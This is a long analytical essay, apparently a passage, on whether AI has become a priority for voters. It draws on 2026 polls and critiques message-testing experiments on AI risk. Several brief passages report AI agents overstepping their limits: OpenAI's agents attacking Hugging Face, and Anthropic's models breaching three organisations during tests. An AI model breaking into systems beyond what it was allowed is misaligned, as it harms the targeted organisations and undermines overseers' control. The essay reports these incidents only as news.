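Some of these issues had become less important to voters before AI reached a similar level. Pew found that abortion and gun policy were considerably less central to Democratic voters than in 2022. In AP-NORC's open question, mentions of abortion or women's rights fell from 16% in December 2024 to 4% a year later, and mentions of the environment fell from 21% to 12%. Ranking above abortion was therefore a weaker sign of high priority in 2026 than it would have been two years earlier.

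Blue Rose also found that AI had risen in importance more than any other issue over the past year. That may well be true, and it is the best sign in these polls that AI's salience is growing. But an issue that starts near the bottom has more room to rise, and a ranking shows only the order of the issues, so neighbouring issues could be a tenth of a point or ten points apart.

A third result came in September 2026, when Emerson, a college polling centre, asked voters about factors in their vote. UA.News reports that the war with Iran came first and that AI regulation came immediately after immigration and gasoline prices. *JAV kadencijos vidurio rinkimai*, a guide to the midterms in the Lithuanian newspaper Kauno diena, lists jobs and tariffs among the other leading factors. When a pollster splits the economy into jobs, tariffs and gasoline, people who worry about money can choose different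 answers. An issue with only one entry, such as AI, then looks stronger next to each of those answers than it would next to a single entry for "the cost of living".

In AP-NORC's polling before the midterms, about 8 in 10 voters said the economy or the cost of living was among their top issues (AP, *Frustrated with Trump, voters overwhelmingly want change in Washington*). Those issues were well ahead of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026).

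### Britain and four other countries

The low priority of AI isn't limited to American election years. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. Trippenbach and colleagues report that people put war, unemployment, mental health, climate change and other problems ahead of the use of AI. Only 31% were confident that AI would benefit humanity. Women and people with lower incomes were more concerned than average.

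Trippenbach and colleagues use the low ranking to argue that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead of extinction. The ranking is consistent with the American polls, so there's little reason to doubt it. But "the use of AI" is a vague problem to rank beside war or unemployment. Someone who expected AI to take her job could reasonably have ranked unemployment first and AI near the bottom.

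In the British survey of December 2025, 69% were concerned about AI, 65% thought it was developing too fast, and 2% thought it was developing too slowly. Excitement was more common among people under 35, Londoners and people who had used AI. Still, most people in every age group were concerned, including 63% of those aged 18 to 24.

The report calls the demand for regulation "a settled consensus" and argues that it isn't an artefact of how people are asked. It cites a series of polls by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, in which support for AI regulation rose from 62% in 2023 to 72% in 2024/25, and a separate poll from late 2025, in which 89% wanted safety to take priority over speed. When pollsters with different methods and wordings agree this closely, the support is probably real. But all these questions were about AI alone, so their agreement can't show that regulation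 is a priority for voters.

The report argues in response that British voters encounter AI in issues they already care about, such as the cost of living, housing and the National Health Service, through pricing algorithms, credit scores and appointment systems. A person angry about her rent may therefore be angry about something that AI helped to cause. That could help a campaigner start a conversation, but it doesn't show that AI itself is a priority for voters because, as the report notes, people don't necessarily label these things as AI. A voter who doesn't connect her rent with AI won't reward a candidate for a good AI policy.

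About 80% of British adults also distrusted their government's ability to control AI, and 18% had at least some trust in it. Americans have similar doubts about government in general. In AP-NORC's December poll, 11% were extremely or very confident that the federal government could make progress on the country's important problems. Several theories predict that people write to politicians only when they think it could work. If so, this distrust may limit what a message can achieve, even among people who want new laws.

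### From 2023 to late 2026

Worry about AI in the United States rose sharply between 2022 and 2023 and was at about the same level in 2025. In Pew's surveys, the share of adults who were more concerned than excited about AI was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022. It rose to 52% in 2023, the year after ChatGPT was released, and was 50% in 2025. Trippenbach and colleagues also describe concern about losing control of AI as steady.

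Fear of losing one's own job rose later. In Gallup's surveys, 15% of American workers worried in 2021 that technology could soon make their job obsolete, and 22% did in 2023. The share reached 27% in 2026, up seven points in a year (Saad, 2026, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*). This question is more personal than whether AI is good or bad, so the rise may matter more for the priority voters give AI.

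AI's priority for voters is harder to track over these years because pollsters began asking about AI at different times and some changed their questions. A survey published by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe in 2019 found that Americans gave risks from AI a relatively low priority. Pew's list of ten voting issues for the 2024 presidential election did not include AI. By 2026 AI was on the list and got 44%. Its addition suggests that Pew had come to see AI as a campaign issue, but there is no earlier rating to compare with the 44%.

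In June 2025, YouGov changed the format of its question "Which of these is the most important issue for you?" People now choose from the full list. Before, they first rated every issue, then chose among those they had rated as equally important. A change in any issue's share between early and late 2025 could therefore come from the new format, a shift in public opinion, or both.

Gallup has not changed the wording of its open question. The share for computers and technology was 1% in April 2026, rounded to zero from May to July, and was 1% again from August to October.

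These results suggest that AI's salience rose from almost nothing to a low level, while worry rose early and then stayed high. The evidence that salience rose is Blue Rose's ranking and AI's inclusion on lists that used to omit it. When respondents can give only one answer, any rise has been too small to detect.

### After the break-ins of summer 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI found that its own AI agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At the end of that month Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests. People who expected AI to become a political issue had often said it would take an event like these. Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, had argued weeks earlier that the danger stays theoretical until voters see the effects in their own lives, and that opinion can collapse once they do.

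Gallup conducted its July interviews from the 1st to the 19th (Gallup, 2026), and OpenAI reached its finding on the 20th. The July poll therefore provides a nearly clean baseline to compare with the three polls taken after the news, in August, September and October.

The category for computers and technology went from less than 0.5% to 1%. That could be a real but very small rise. Gallup interviews about 1,000 people a month, so 1% is about ten people, and less than 0.5% could be four. The category was also at 1% in April, before the incidents. If AI's true share had jumped to 3%, three polls in a row would almost certainly not have shown 1%. The polls therefore rule out a large rise in the share of Americans who consider AI the country's most important problem, unless Gallup put most of those answers in other categories.

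People's priorities could still have changed by a smaller amount without the polls showing it, because other problems were getting worse. Between July and October, the share who named inflation in Gallup's question rose from 11% to 17%, and the share for fuel prices rose from 2% to 7%. Consumer prices in September were 3.7% higher than a year before, and gasoline prices rose 9.1% in that month alone, according to Outlook India's *Trump Agenda Trails Cost Of Living And Iran War In Voters' Priorities*. The Iran war was pushing up energy costs, and the parties were campaigning on both.

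A rating question asked in the same words in June and September could have detected a smaller change. Pew's 44% and Emerson's September result are each a single measurement, so neither can show a change. The increase in workers' fear for their jobs was measured over a whole year and concerns a different danger.

Jain compares AI with abortion, which became a priority for many more Americans after the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to it in 2022. In AP-NORC's open question, 2% of Americans named abortion or women's rights as a problem for the government in 2020. In December 2024, just after a presidential campaign in which Democrats talked about abortion constantly, 16% did. That rise was far larger than any for AI, but a year later the share had fallen to 4%.

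The difference between the two events matters for Jain's argument, because the court's decision changed what millions of women could do, whereas the victims of the break-ins were organisations, most of them unknown to voters. The summer of 2026 is thus a fair test of whether alarming news about AI agents makes AI a top priority, and it seems not to. We can infer little from that summer about what would happen if AI hurt many people directly.

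### Which worry people mean

Someone who tells a pollster that AI is very important to her vote may be thinking of her job, her child's phone, a data centre near her house or the end of the world. Polls suggest that jobs are a large part of the worry about AI. In Britain, 74% of adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Gizmodo reports that in Blue Rose's American poll, nearly four in five were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from AI job losses. UA.News reports that half of the people in a Pew survey were seriously concerned about AI's effect on the economy.

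Many more people fear for jobs in general than the 27% of American workers who fear for their own. If people mostly prioritise issues in which they have a personal stake, that 27% is probably the better guide to how many could come to treat AI as an economic priority.

Some people may already have AI in mind when they name another problem, such as jobs. In AP-NORC's December poll, 14% of those who named any problem mentioned unemployment or jobs, up from 11% a year before. Even if all of them were thinking of AI, which is surely a large overestimate, AI would still be well behind health care reform, at 21%, and immigration, at 44%.

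EconoTimes cites a poll in which 72% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their community. People can oppose a data centre because of noise, water use or electricity bills, whatever they think of AI. Pollsters who combine data centres and AI in a single answer can't distinguish these people from those who fear the technology.

The British survey separated the dangers in the most detail, asking people how concerned they were about 14 risks and how likely they thought various outcomes were. Deepfakes ranked highest for concern, with 51% extremely concerned. At least a third were extremely concerned about privacy, children's safety and nuclear risk. People feared and expected the loss of privacy, the replacement of low-paid jobs and the manipulation of financial markets. They also worried about threats to children, biological weapons and AI control of nuclear weapons, but thought these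 were less likely.

None of this measures the salience of catastrophic risk, which few pollsters have tried to measure. The Argument's poll comes closest, because the same people answered questions about extinction and about their top issues. In that poll, 27% of voters thought that AI would probably cause human extinction, but most of them (25% of all voters) didn't put AI among their top two issues. Only about 2% of voters held that view and put AI in their top two. In total, 6% of voters put AI in their top two, so about 4% did so without thinking that AI would probably cause extinction.

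| | Put AI in their top two | Share of the group |
|---|---|---|
| Thought extinction likely (27% of voters) | about 2% of voters | about 7% |
| Everyone else (73% of voters) | about 4% of voters | about 5% |

Because the published figures are rounded, the 7% could be anything from about 4% to 11%. Anywhere in that range, people who expected AI to end humanity were hardly more likely than other voters to make AI a priority. About two-thirds of those who prioritised AI were not among the people who thought extinction likely, although rounding makes that fraction uncertain too. Most of the few voters who prioritised AI in June 2026 seem to have done so for some other reason.

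In its headline, the magazine goes further and says that these voters "don't care". But a person can care about an issue she ranks third or fourth. She may also rank extinction low because she thinks it is a century away or that no politician could prevent it. Some people who call extinction likely in a survey may mean only that they dislike where AI is going, since it would be strange to expect the end of humanity and rank it below grocery prices. To find out which explanations are right, a pollster could list loss of control over AI as a separate issue, alongside jobs lost to AI and children's safety online, and ask people who don't choose it why.

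## Message experiments that measure attitudes and intentions

Several research teams and campaign groups have tested messages about the dangers of AI. Most relied on people's answers to questions about how likely a catastrophe is, whether they support a law, or whether they would talk to a friend about AI. The results are fairly good evidence that a short text can make AI seem more dangerous, but they provide almost no evidence on whether it can make AI a priority.

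### Catastrophes and present harms

Critics of warnings about human extinction from AI often argue that these warnings distract people from the harm AI is already doing. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three experiments between February and June 2024, with 9,300 participants in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. Participants in three groups read five news headlines, each with a few opening lines. One group read about AI catastrophes, another about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third about the benefits of AI. A control group read no headlines. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the three sets differed in content but not in tone.

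Participants then rated good and bad outcomes in up to three ways: whether AI could cause them, how likely they were in the next ten years, and how much impact they would have. The catastrophe headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, the average rating rose by 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, as if about one reader in four had moved up a point. On a ten-point scale, it rose by 0.31, but this was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the many comparisons they had made.

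The evidence on whether catastrophe headlines distract people from present harms is less clear. In the second experiment, people who read the headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed significance after the correction. In the third experiment, which was larger, those who read them rated the impact 0.11 points higher, which could easily be chance. On the other questions, ratings of present harms rose or stayed about the same. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction, which seems right, although the experiments could have missed a small effect.

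Hoes and Gilardi describe these results as changes in "concern", but none of the three questions measures how worried people are. Perceived risk and worry can differ a great deal. Wilson, in *Effective AI Outreach*, cites a 2023 survey by the research organisation Rethink Priorities in which 22% of American adults thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within 50 years, but fewer than 10% worried a lot about AI in everyday life.

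The experiments also don't test whether people come to see AI as a priority compared with other issues, such as the cost of living. All the reported questions are about AI, and people rated each outcome separately, so they could give high ratings to both extinction and bias. Someone who becomes more convinced of both dangers may still consider the cost of living the country's biggest problem. As in the Covid studies, people could take on a new worry without dropping an old one, but AI can rise in a ranking of issues only if another issue falls.

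Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants how important other societal issues were, and included two questions about petitions. The main text gives no results for these questions, but the data are public, so other researchers could check whether the catastrophe headlines made other issues seem less important. Those ratings would still not show how participants ranked AI among the issues.

Politicians and funders could be distracted even if the public isn't. The experiments leave this question open, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, points out.

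### Fear, hope and individual victims

In 2023 a master's student at the University of Oxford tested whether a frightening article about AI works better than a hopeful one. The student randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles. All three explained that powerful AI could lead to catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. The fear article described only the risks, the hope article emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope.

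The fear article raised perceived risk the most. On a seven-point scale, 9% of its readers gave the risk the highest rating, compared with 2% of the control group. It also produced the largest increase in support for a six-month pause in some AI development.

The results for regulation were different. The student asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI in the way that the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. Support was higher after all three articles than in the control group, and highest after the hope article, but the differences between the articles could be due to chance. The study suggests that the article that frightens people most doesn't necessarily win the most support for a policy, but it doesn't establish that hope is better than fear at winning support for regulation.

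The student's explanation is that readers of the hope article were more likely to believe regulation would work, and found the article more credible. This would fit the theory that frightening messages need to offer a workable response to the danger. But the student randomly assigned the articles people read, not their beliefs, so people who already favoured regulation may have been more inclined to say it would work.

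The study also measured intentions. Readers of the fear and hope articles were somewhat more likely than the control group to say they would look for more information about AI risks, or start a conversation about them, in the next six months. Both are easier to promise than writing to a politician, and nobody checked whether people did them.

This is early evidence. The student wrote only one article of each kind, so some other difference between the articles could explain the results. The student later called the work "highly imperfect", partly because it tested too many things at once. Americans had also heard far less about AI in 2023 than they had by 2026.

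*If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* describes a study in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read one story about harm from AI. All the stories increased concern, but those with an identifiable victim increased it more than those with statistics, apparently because readers found them more vivid. The study measured concern, so it doesn't show whether stories about one victim would also raise more money for a charity. They might, since people are often more willing to help one person than a large number, but a vivid story could also move people without suggesting anything for them to do.

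### What "potential to mobilize" meant

The Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, ran the test that comes closest to campaign practice. They measured which messages people preferred, not whether the messages mobilised them. In the summary of their article, however, Trippenbach and colleagues claim that messages about jobs and children "have the highest potential to mobilize people", while existential risk does worst.

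Trippenbach and colleagues wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans answered 15 questions each, using a method called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each question showed four messages, and the respondent picked the best and the worst. The researchers describe this choice in two ways, as which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative, and as which messages were most and least "compelling". Under either description, respondents compared messages with each other and did not say whether they would sign anything.

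Each message appeared about 3,500 times in total. A simple way to score a MaxDiff test is:

score = (times picked as best − times picked as worst) / times shown

In an invented example, a message that 1,225 people picked as best and 525 picked as worst would score (1,225 − 525) / 3,500 = 0.2. Because every question produces one best and one worst message, the scores of all 18 average about zero. One message would still rank first if none of the 18 moved anyone to act, or if all of them were excellent. The test can therefore help a campaign choose between two messages, but it can't show that either is worth sending.

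This explains why the low score for existential risk doesn't conflict with Hoes and Gilardi's results. Their catastrophe headlines changed people's beliefs compared with reading nothing, while the MaxDiff respondents found messages about extinction less compelling than messages about jobs. Neither result shows how many people would write to Congress.

The ranking seems fairly solid. Existential risk came last or second to last in most demographic groups, although it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. But each theme had only three messages, so a single message could shift its average. An unpopular message about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real pulled down the mental health average, and without it that theme scored about zero. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about existential risk, so people don't seem to reject every message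 about catastrophe.

The researchers' own focus groups give reason to doubt the claim about jobs. Participants cared deeply about their jobs, but they rarely connected the danger to politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A message about jobs could be the most compelling of the 18 and still lead people to take a course rather than sign a petition.

All four authors work for organisations that try to influence policy or public opinion, and they chose the themes, wrote the messages and called the result "mobilization". That doesn't make the data wrong. They acknowledge that future research should use controlled studies and measure behaviour, including donations and membership of organisations.

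### Tests without a control group

Some newer tests have no control group, so they provide weaker evidence about what a message changes. The most recent is in *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) by Engagious, an American research firm. The firm held focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women in July and August 2026. In a dial test, participants turn a dial up or down as they listen to a script, so researchers can see which passages they like.

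In the first round, the script cited warnings by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found the warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Engagious reports that this account had "a sizable persuasive effect" and that many participants were horrified. It recommends a script that begins with present problems such as jobs and data centres, then covers the attack and future catastrophes, and ends with specific regulations.

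A real incident may well be more convincing than a chief executive's prediction. But between the rounds, Engagious also replaced an argument that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising, and added an acknowledgement that the risks sound like science fiction. The rounds took place weeks apart, while news about the attack was still coming out. The report gives no number of participants, no dial scores and no comparison with people who heard a different script at the same time, so readers can't tell how large the effect was or what caused it.

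Two of its observations are still useful. In the first round, participants supported the six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophes, so a campaign for those policies may not need to create that worry first. Most participants also had not heard of the Hugging Face attack before their session. If that was true of Americans generally, it may partly explain why mentions of AI barely rose that summer when Gallup asked about the country's most important problem, since an event can't change the priorities of people who haven't heard of it.

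*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard talk in March 2026. Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that advanced AI could cause human extinction, and Kestin, a Harvard physicist, raised counterarguments. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the same questions before and after the talk.

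The median estimate of the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent human disempowerment rose from about 50% to about 70%, but this was a move of only one answer, because people chose from seven ranges. The mean rose by 6 percentage points, and 61% of people didn't change their answer. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

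There was no control group here either, and people who had just spent an hour with the speaker may have felt some pressure to agree, even in an anonymous survey. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If people who found the talk unconvincing were more likely to leave early or skip the second survey, the measured rise is too large. The audience was also unusual because its members had chosen to attend a talk on this subject.

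The Harvard survey included a question about priority, but it doesn't measure salience, because people can agree without ranking AI against any other issue. The share who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war rose from 93% before the talk to 96% afterwards, and the share who agreed strongly rose from 73% to 85%. In a 2023 national poll, 70% of American voters agreed with the same statement.

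In Wilson's pilot study, 100 people each read one of four short texts about AI risk and then said how it had changed their views. After about three minutes, 79% called themselves more concerned and 81% more supportive of regulation. But people are poor judges of how much a text has changed them, and asking them directly tends to encourage them to say that it worked. The 79% therefore isn't comparable with the quarter of a point that Hoes and Gilardi found by comparing randomly assigned groups. A fifth of Wilson's participants were also his friends and family, and the differences between the four texts were small enough to be due to chance.

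### How rarely salience appears

The table compares the outcomes in six of these studies. "None" means that the study reports no such measure.

| Study | Concern or perceived risk | Policy support | Salience | Vote weight | Intention | Recorded action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | Perceived risk | Asked, no result in the main text | Importance of other issues asked, no result in the main text | None | Petition support asked, no result in the main text | Petition signing listed, no result in the main text |
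| Oxford fear and hope study | Perceived risk | Regulation and a pause | None | None | Looking for information, starting a conversation | None |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | None | None | None | None | Only a comparison of messages | None |
| Engagious | Reactions to a script | Six policies | None | None | None | None |
| Kestin and Soares | Perceived risk | None | None, only agreement that AI risk should be a priority | None | None | None |
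| Wilson | Change reported by participants | Change reported by participants | None | None | None | None |

None of the six studies reports how a message changed AI's place among other issues, though measuring this would have taken little extra work. Hoes and Gilardi's third experiment had 4,800 people, or 1,200 per group if they were divided equally. If 1% of the control group named AI as the country's most important problem, groups of that size would give researchers about an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 2.5%. Confirming a rise would require a second interview, but if there were no rise even straight after people read the headlines, a large effect on salience would be very unlikely.

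### What stated intentions add

Stated intentions provide some information that attitudes don't. A person asked whether she would write to her representative has to think about the act as well as the danger. If a message raises concern but not even stated willingness to act, it is unlikely to produce many letters unless it also makes them easier to write.

A rise in stated willingness is harder to interpret, because people tend to overstate what they will do. Economists have measured this by comparing what people say they would pay for something with what they pay when the money is real. In 2005 James Murphy and colleagues reviewed 28 such studies. In the median comparison, the hypothetical amount was 1.35 times the real one, and a few very large overstatements pulled the average up to 2.6 times. People who say they would sign a petition about AI also don't have to follow through.

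Only a minority of Americans contact a member of Congress in a given year. In a survey by IDEA (2025), a democracy institute at Ohio State University, 21.7% of Americans said they had done so or tried to in the past 12 months. Other estimates are between 8% and 15%. These figures cover every issue over a whole year, so if 40% of people say after watching a video that they would contact Congress about AI, most of them probably won't.

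People also use the word "contact" loosely. Of the 219 people who told IDEA they had contacted Congress, half had sent an email, but about a third counted answering an online poll or survey, and a quarter counted signing a petition. When an experimenter asks about "contacting your representative" and has a phone call in mind, a respondent may be thinking of something as small as answering an online poll.

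Exaggerated intentions matter less for comparing messages if everyone exaggerates to the same degree. Suppose 40% of a control group and 46% of people who read a warning say they would write to Congress, but only one in 20 of them follows through. Then 2% of the control group and 2.3% of the readers write. The warning still increases writing, but by 0.3 percentage points instead of 6. If the extra 6 percentage points came from people who said yes only to please the researcher, the warning has no effect on how many people write.

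Suppose a second message leaves stated willingness at 40% but includes a draft letter, and one in ten of the willing send it, so 4% of all its readers write. A campaign that chose by stated intention would pick the warning, even though it produces little more than half as many letters. Researchers have to count what people do to catch this mistake, as Battiston and colleagues and the research group Social Change Lab have done with messages about AI.

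## Message experiments that record what people do about AI

At least two experiments have shown people a message about the dangers of AI and then offered them a real petition to sign. The larger one, reported in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Almost 43% said they would sign a petition and about 3% did, but the researchers could not tell which message the signers had read. Social Change Lab, a research group, ran the smaller one in Britain, where more than a quarter of participants reportedly signed. The reported figures include only that total, so they don't show whether one message produced more signatures than another.

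### Three speeches about jobs

Battiston and colleagues ran their survey in October and early November 2024. Participants first answered questions about robots, AI and employment, and about two-thirds expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Three randomly chosen groups then read a short political speech written by the researchers, and a control group read nothing.

The optimistic speech promised higher productivity, new jobs and policies to promote AI. The pessimistic speech predicted fewer jobs, lower wages and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. The balanced speech called the effects uncertain, described both possibilities, and promised to promote AI and protect workers. All three were about the economy, so the experiment can't show how people respond to warnings about extinction or loss of control.

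After reading a speech, participants had to pick its two topics from a list of five before they could go on. Everyone then said whether policymakers should intervene on automation and AI. On a later page, participants could choose one of three Change.org petitions to sign, or decline to sign any. The petitions closely followed the three speeches, and American participants learned that the petitions would go to the president and every member of Congress.

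In the control group, 64% wanted policymakers to intervene and 45% said they would sign a petition (17% the pessimistic one, 16% the balanced one and 12% the optimistic one). The table shows how each speech changed these figures, in percentage points.

| Speech | Wants intervention | Would sign any petition | Optimistic petition | Balanced petition | Pessimistic petition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
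| Optimistic | −2.6 | −3.0 | −1.3 | +0.6 | −2.3 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | −3.5 | −3.4 | +1.3 | −1.4 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +0.8 | −0.9 | +0.8 | +0.9 |

The margin of error is about 2.5 points for signing at least one petition and a little under 2 points for each individual petition, so many of the smaller changes could be due to chance.

The pessimistic speech raised support for intervention by 6.7 points, and its readers were 12.1 points more likely to mention job losses when they explained their answer. But it had no significant effect on willingness to sign. The true effect could be anything from a fall of nearly 2 points to a rise of more than 3.

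This looks like a case of a message that persuades people without mobilising them, but a rise of 6.7 points in policy support may just be too small to show up in the petition results. Suppose that 55% of people who want intervention would sign a petition, and 28% of those who don't (these rates are invented, but they give about 45% overall, as in the control group). If the people whom the speech convinced then behaved exactly like those who already wanted intervention, willingness to sign would rise by:

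6.7 × (0.55 − 0.28) ≈ 1.8 percentage points

That is within the margin of error, so the experiment is consistent both with newly convinced people being as ready to sign as anyone else who wants intervention and with none of them being ready.

The researchers didn't ask how worried people were after the speeches. The closest question was about the chance of losing one's own job to automation or AI within five years, and the groups' answers didn't differ significantly. So the pessimistic speech convinced more people that politicians should act, apparently without making them feel their own jobs were in danger. If people mostly act on issues that affect them personally, that may explain why few of them became more willing to sign.

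All three speeches, including the optimistic one, also slightly raised support for redistribution, training, and regulating or breaking up large technology companies. An optimistic speech is unlikely to persuade people that these companies should be broken up. Reading anything about the subject may have led people to select more policies in the survey, and the experiment can't rule this out because its control group read nothing.

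### Whether politicising AI puts people off

In Battiston and colleagues' experiment, two of the three speeches reduced willingness to sign, but the pessimistic one, which most resembles a campaign's warning, did not. These results support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion, which is that politicising AI reduces mobilisation and that this helps to explain why parties say so little about it.

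The reductions also look like reactions to what the speeches said about AI, and may have nothing to do with politics. People who had read that AI would create jobs were less willing to sign a petition against its dangers, and people who had read that it might destroy jobs were less willing to sign one in its favour. The balanced speech reduced willingness to sign by 3.5 points, almost the same as its effect on the optimistic petition.

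A campaign for stricter rules would lose little from any of the three speeches. It would care about the pessimistic and balanced petitions together, since both ask politicians to protect workers. Their combined share fell by 1.7 points after the optimistic speech and 0.1 after the balanced one, and rose by 1.7 after the pessimistic one. All of these changes are small enough to be due to chance. A campaign that wanted only the pessimistic petition would have more reason for concern in the United States, where the balanced speech cut support for that petition by 4.4 points.

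To find out whether politicisation itself puts people off, researchers would have to show some participants the same text from a source outside politics, such as an economist. They could also show participants two parties disagreeing about AI, which is usually what makes an issue political. The speeches in this experiment had no party label and no opponent.

Uneven dropout is another problem, though it probably doesn't explain the results. Participants in every group except the control had to answer questions about a speech's topics. Some quit at that point, and they were more often young, poor or less educated. When the researchers reweighted the groups to match, the effects were slightly stronger. Readers of the pessimistic speech also faced the same kind of questions and didn't become less willing to sign.

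A further check, which kept only people who had made few mistakes on those questions, is less convincing because it could remove careless readers only from the groups that had read a speech. The negative effects of the optimistic and balanced speeches roughly doubled, to more than 6 points, and the researchers suggest that the main results may therefore understate the effects of political messages. But if careful readers are less inclined to sign petitions anyway, removing the careless ones would make every speech look more demobilising. The estimates for all the speeches did shift in that direction. Even the pessimistic speech went from a rise of 0.8 points to a fall of 1.6, though neither is statistically significant.

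The average also hides groups that the pessimistic speech did seem to mobilise. Among participants over 65, it raised willingness to sign by 6.7 points overall and by 7.7 points for the pessimistic petition. Among people not in work, education or training, it raised overall willingness by 5.1 points. The two groups probably overlap, and the researchers examined 12 such subgroups, so one or two could stand out by chance. But the 7.7-point increase is about four times its standard error, which is hard to attribute to chance even with 12 subgroups.

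Most people over 65 have no job to lose, so this result does not fit well with the theory that a personal stake leads people to act. Battiston and colleagues think their participants were responding more to what AI would do to society than to what it would do to them. Retired people may also have more time for petitions, although that would explain a high rate of signing better than an increase in it.

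The results by country are too imprecise to show whether the speeches worked differently in different places. In the United States, the optimistic and balanced speeches each reduced willingness to sign by 5.1 points. In Germany and Italy, the reductions were between 1.4 and 3 points, and none was significant by itself. The differences between the countries weren't significant either.

The speeches changed opinions and willingness to sign in partly different people. Opinions changed mostly among people who had held the opposite view of AI beforehand. Willingness to sign fell mostly among the about three in ten people who had given no clear view when asked how AI was affecting jobs. Researchers who test a message only on people with strong opinions about AI could miss that drop.

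Battiston and colleagues also argue that the public is too moderate on AI for populist parties to gain much from it. They measure polarisation among people who have taken a side or a middle position:

polarisation = 4 × share of optimists × share of pessimists

The index is four times the share of optimists multiplied by the share of pessimists, so it is 1 when people are split evenly between the two and 0 when either group is empty. It was 0.33 for the opinions people gave before the speeches. Among those who later signed on Change.org, 12% chose the optimistic petition and 36% the pessimistic one, so the index was 4 × 0.12 × 0.36 ≈ 0.17.

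Despite that fall, signers weren't necessarily moderate. Another 52% signed the balanced petition, so 88% of signers asked politicians to protect workers from AI. If nearly all the people who act on an issue want protection, the issue could be quite attractive to a politician who offers it.

### From 43% to 3%

About 4,900 participants said they would sign a petition and 320 did, or roughly one in 15. Some of the others probably never meant to sign, but the survey also made signing harder than necessary.

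Battiston and colleagues wanted to put the petition link next to the question about signing, but the polling company did not allow it. People who said yes therefore saw the link only on the final screen, after several more pages of questions about their jobs, households, income, trust in institutions and use of technology. By then they had finished the work they were being paid for. The survey had also promised them anonymity, while a signature on Change.org is public. The researchers added about 30 fake signatures to each petition so that the first real signers wouldn't feel exposed.

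The drop from 43% to 3% is a poor estimate of how many people lie about signing petitions, because it also includes people who forgot, got impatient or had second thoughts about privacy. The experiment can't separate these causes. A campaign that puts the link directly under its message should lose fewer people.

A campaign also can't use the 3% to predict how many signatures it would get from the public. Battiston and colleagues calculate that, scaled up to the population, it would come to 6.8 million signatures in the United States, 3.3 million in Germany and 1.8 million in Italy. But unlike most people who come across a petition, their participants had agreed to take a paid survey and had spent about 15 minutes thinking about AI before they saw one.

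People who followed through also made different choices from people who said they would sign. In the control group, about 27% of those willing to sign chose the optimistic petition, but it received only 12% of the actual signatures. The balanced petition's share rose from about 36% to 52%. The pessimistic petition was slightly ahead of the balanced one in the survey but well behind it on the website, so a campaign that relied on stated willingness would have predicted the wrong order.

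The most important missing result is whether any of the speeches led more people to sign. Battiston and colleagues registered a plan before the survey, *Beliefs and attitudes on automation and AI* (2024), in which they intended to match signatures to participants by comparing the time of each signature with the time each questionnaire ended. In the published paper, they write that they could not trace signatures back to the speeches.

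The researchers could see how many people in each group clicked on the link, and comparing those numbers would have been a randomised test of behaviour. The paper uses the clicks only to estimate how much each group contributed to the fall in polarisation. Its claim about mobilisation therefore rests on what people said they would do.

### How many people such an experiment needs

Even if the researchers had traced every signature, they would have had too few to detect a modest effect. For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is approximately:

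n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the share who sign in the control group and p₂ the share who sign after the message. The 1.96 sets the usual standard for statistical significance, and the 0.84 gives the experiment an 80% chance of meeting it if the effect is real. Suppose a message raises signing from 3% to 4%:

n = 7.84 × (0.0291 + 0.0384) / 0.0001 ≈ 5,300

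So the experiment needs about 5,300 people in each group, or 10,600 in total, to test a single message. Because the difference between the shares is squared, halving the effect nearly quadruples the number of people needed.

| Signing without the message | Signing with the message | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6% | about 750 |
| 3% | 5% | about 1,500 |
| 3% | 4% | about 5,300 |
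| 3% | 3.5% | about 19,700 |

Battiston and colleagues had 3,304 people in the control group and 2,650 who read the pessimistic speech. If 2.8% of the control group signed, the speech would have had to raise that share to about 4.1% for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. That is an increase of nearly half, which messages seldom achieve.

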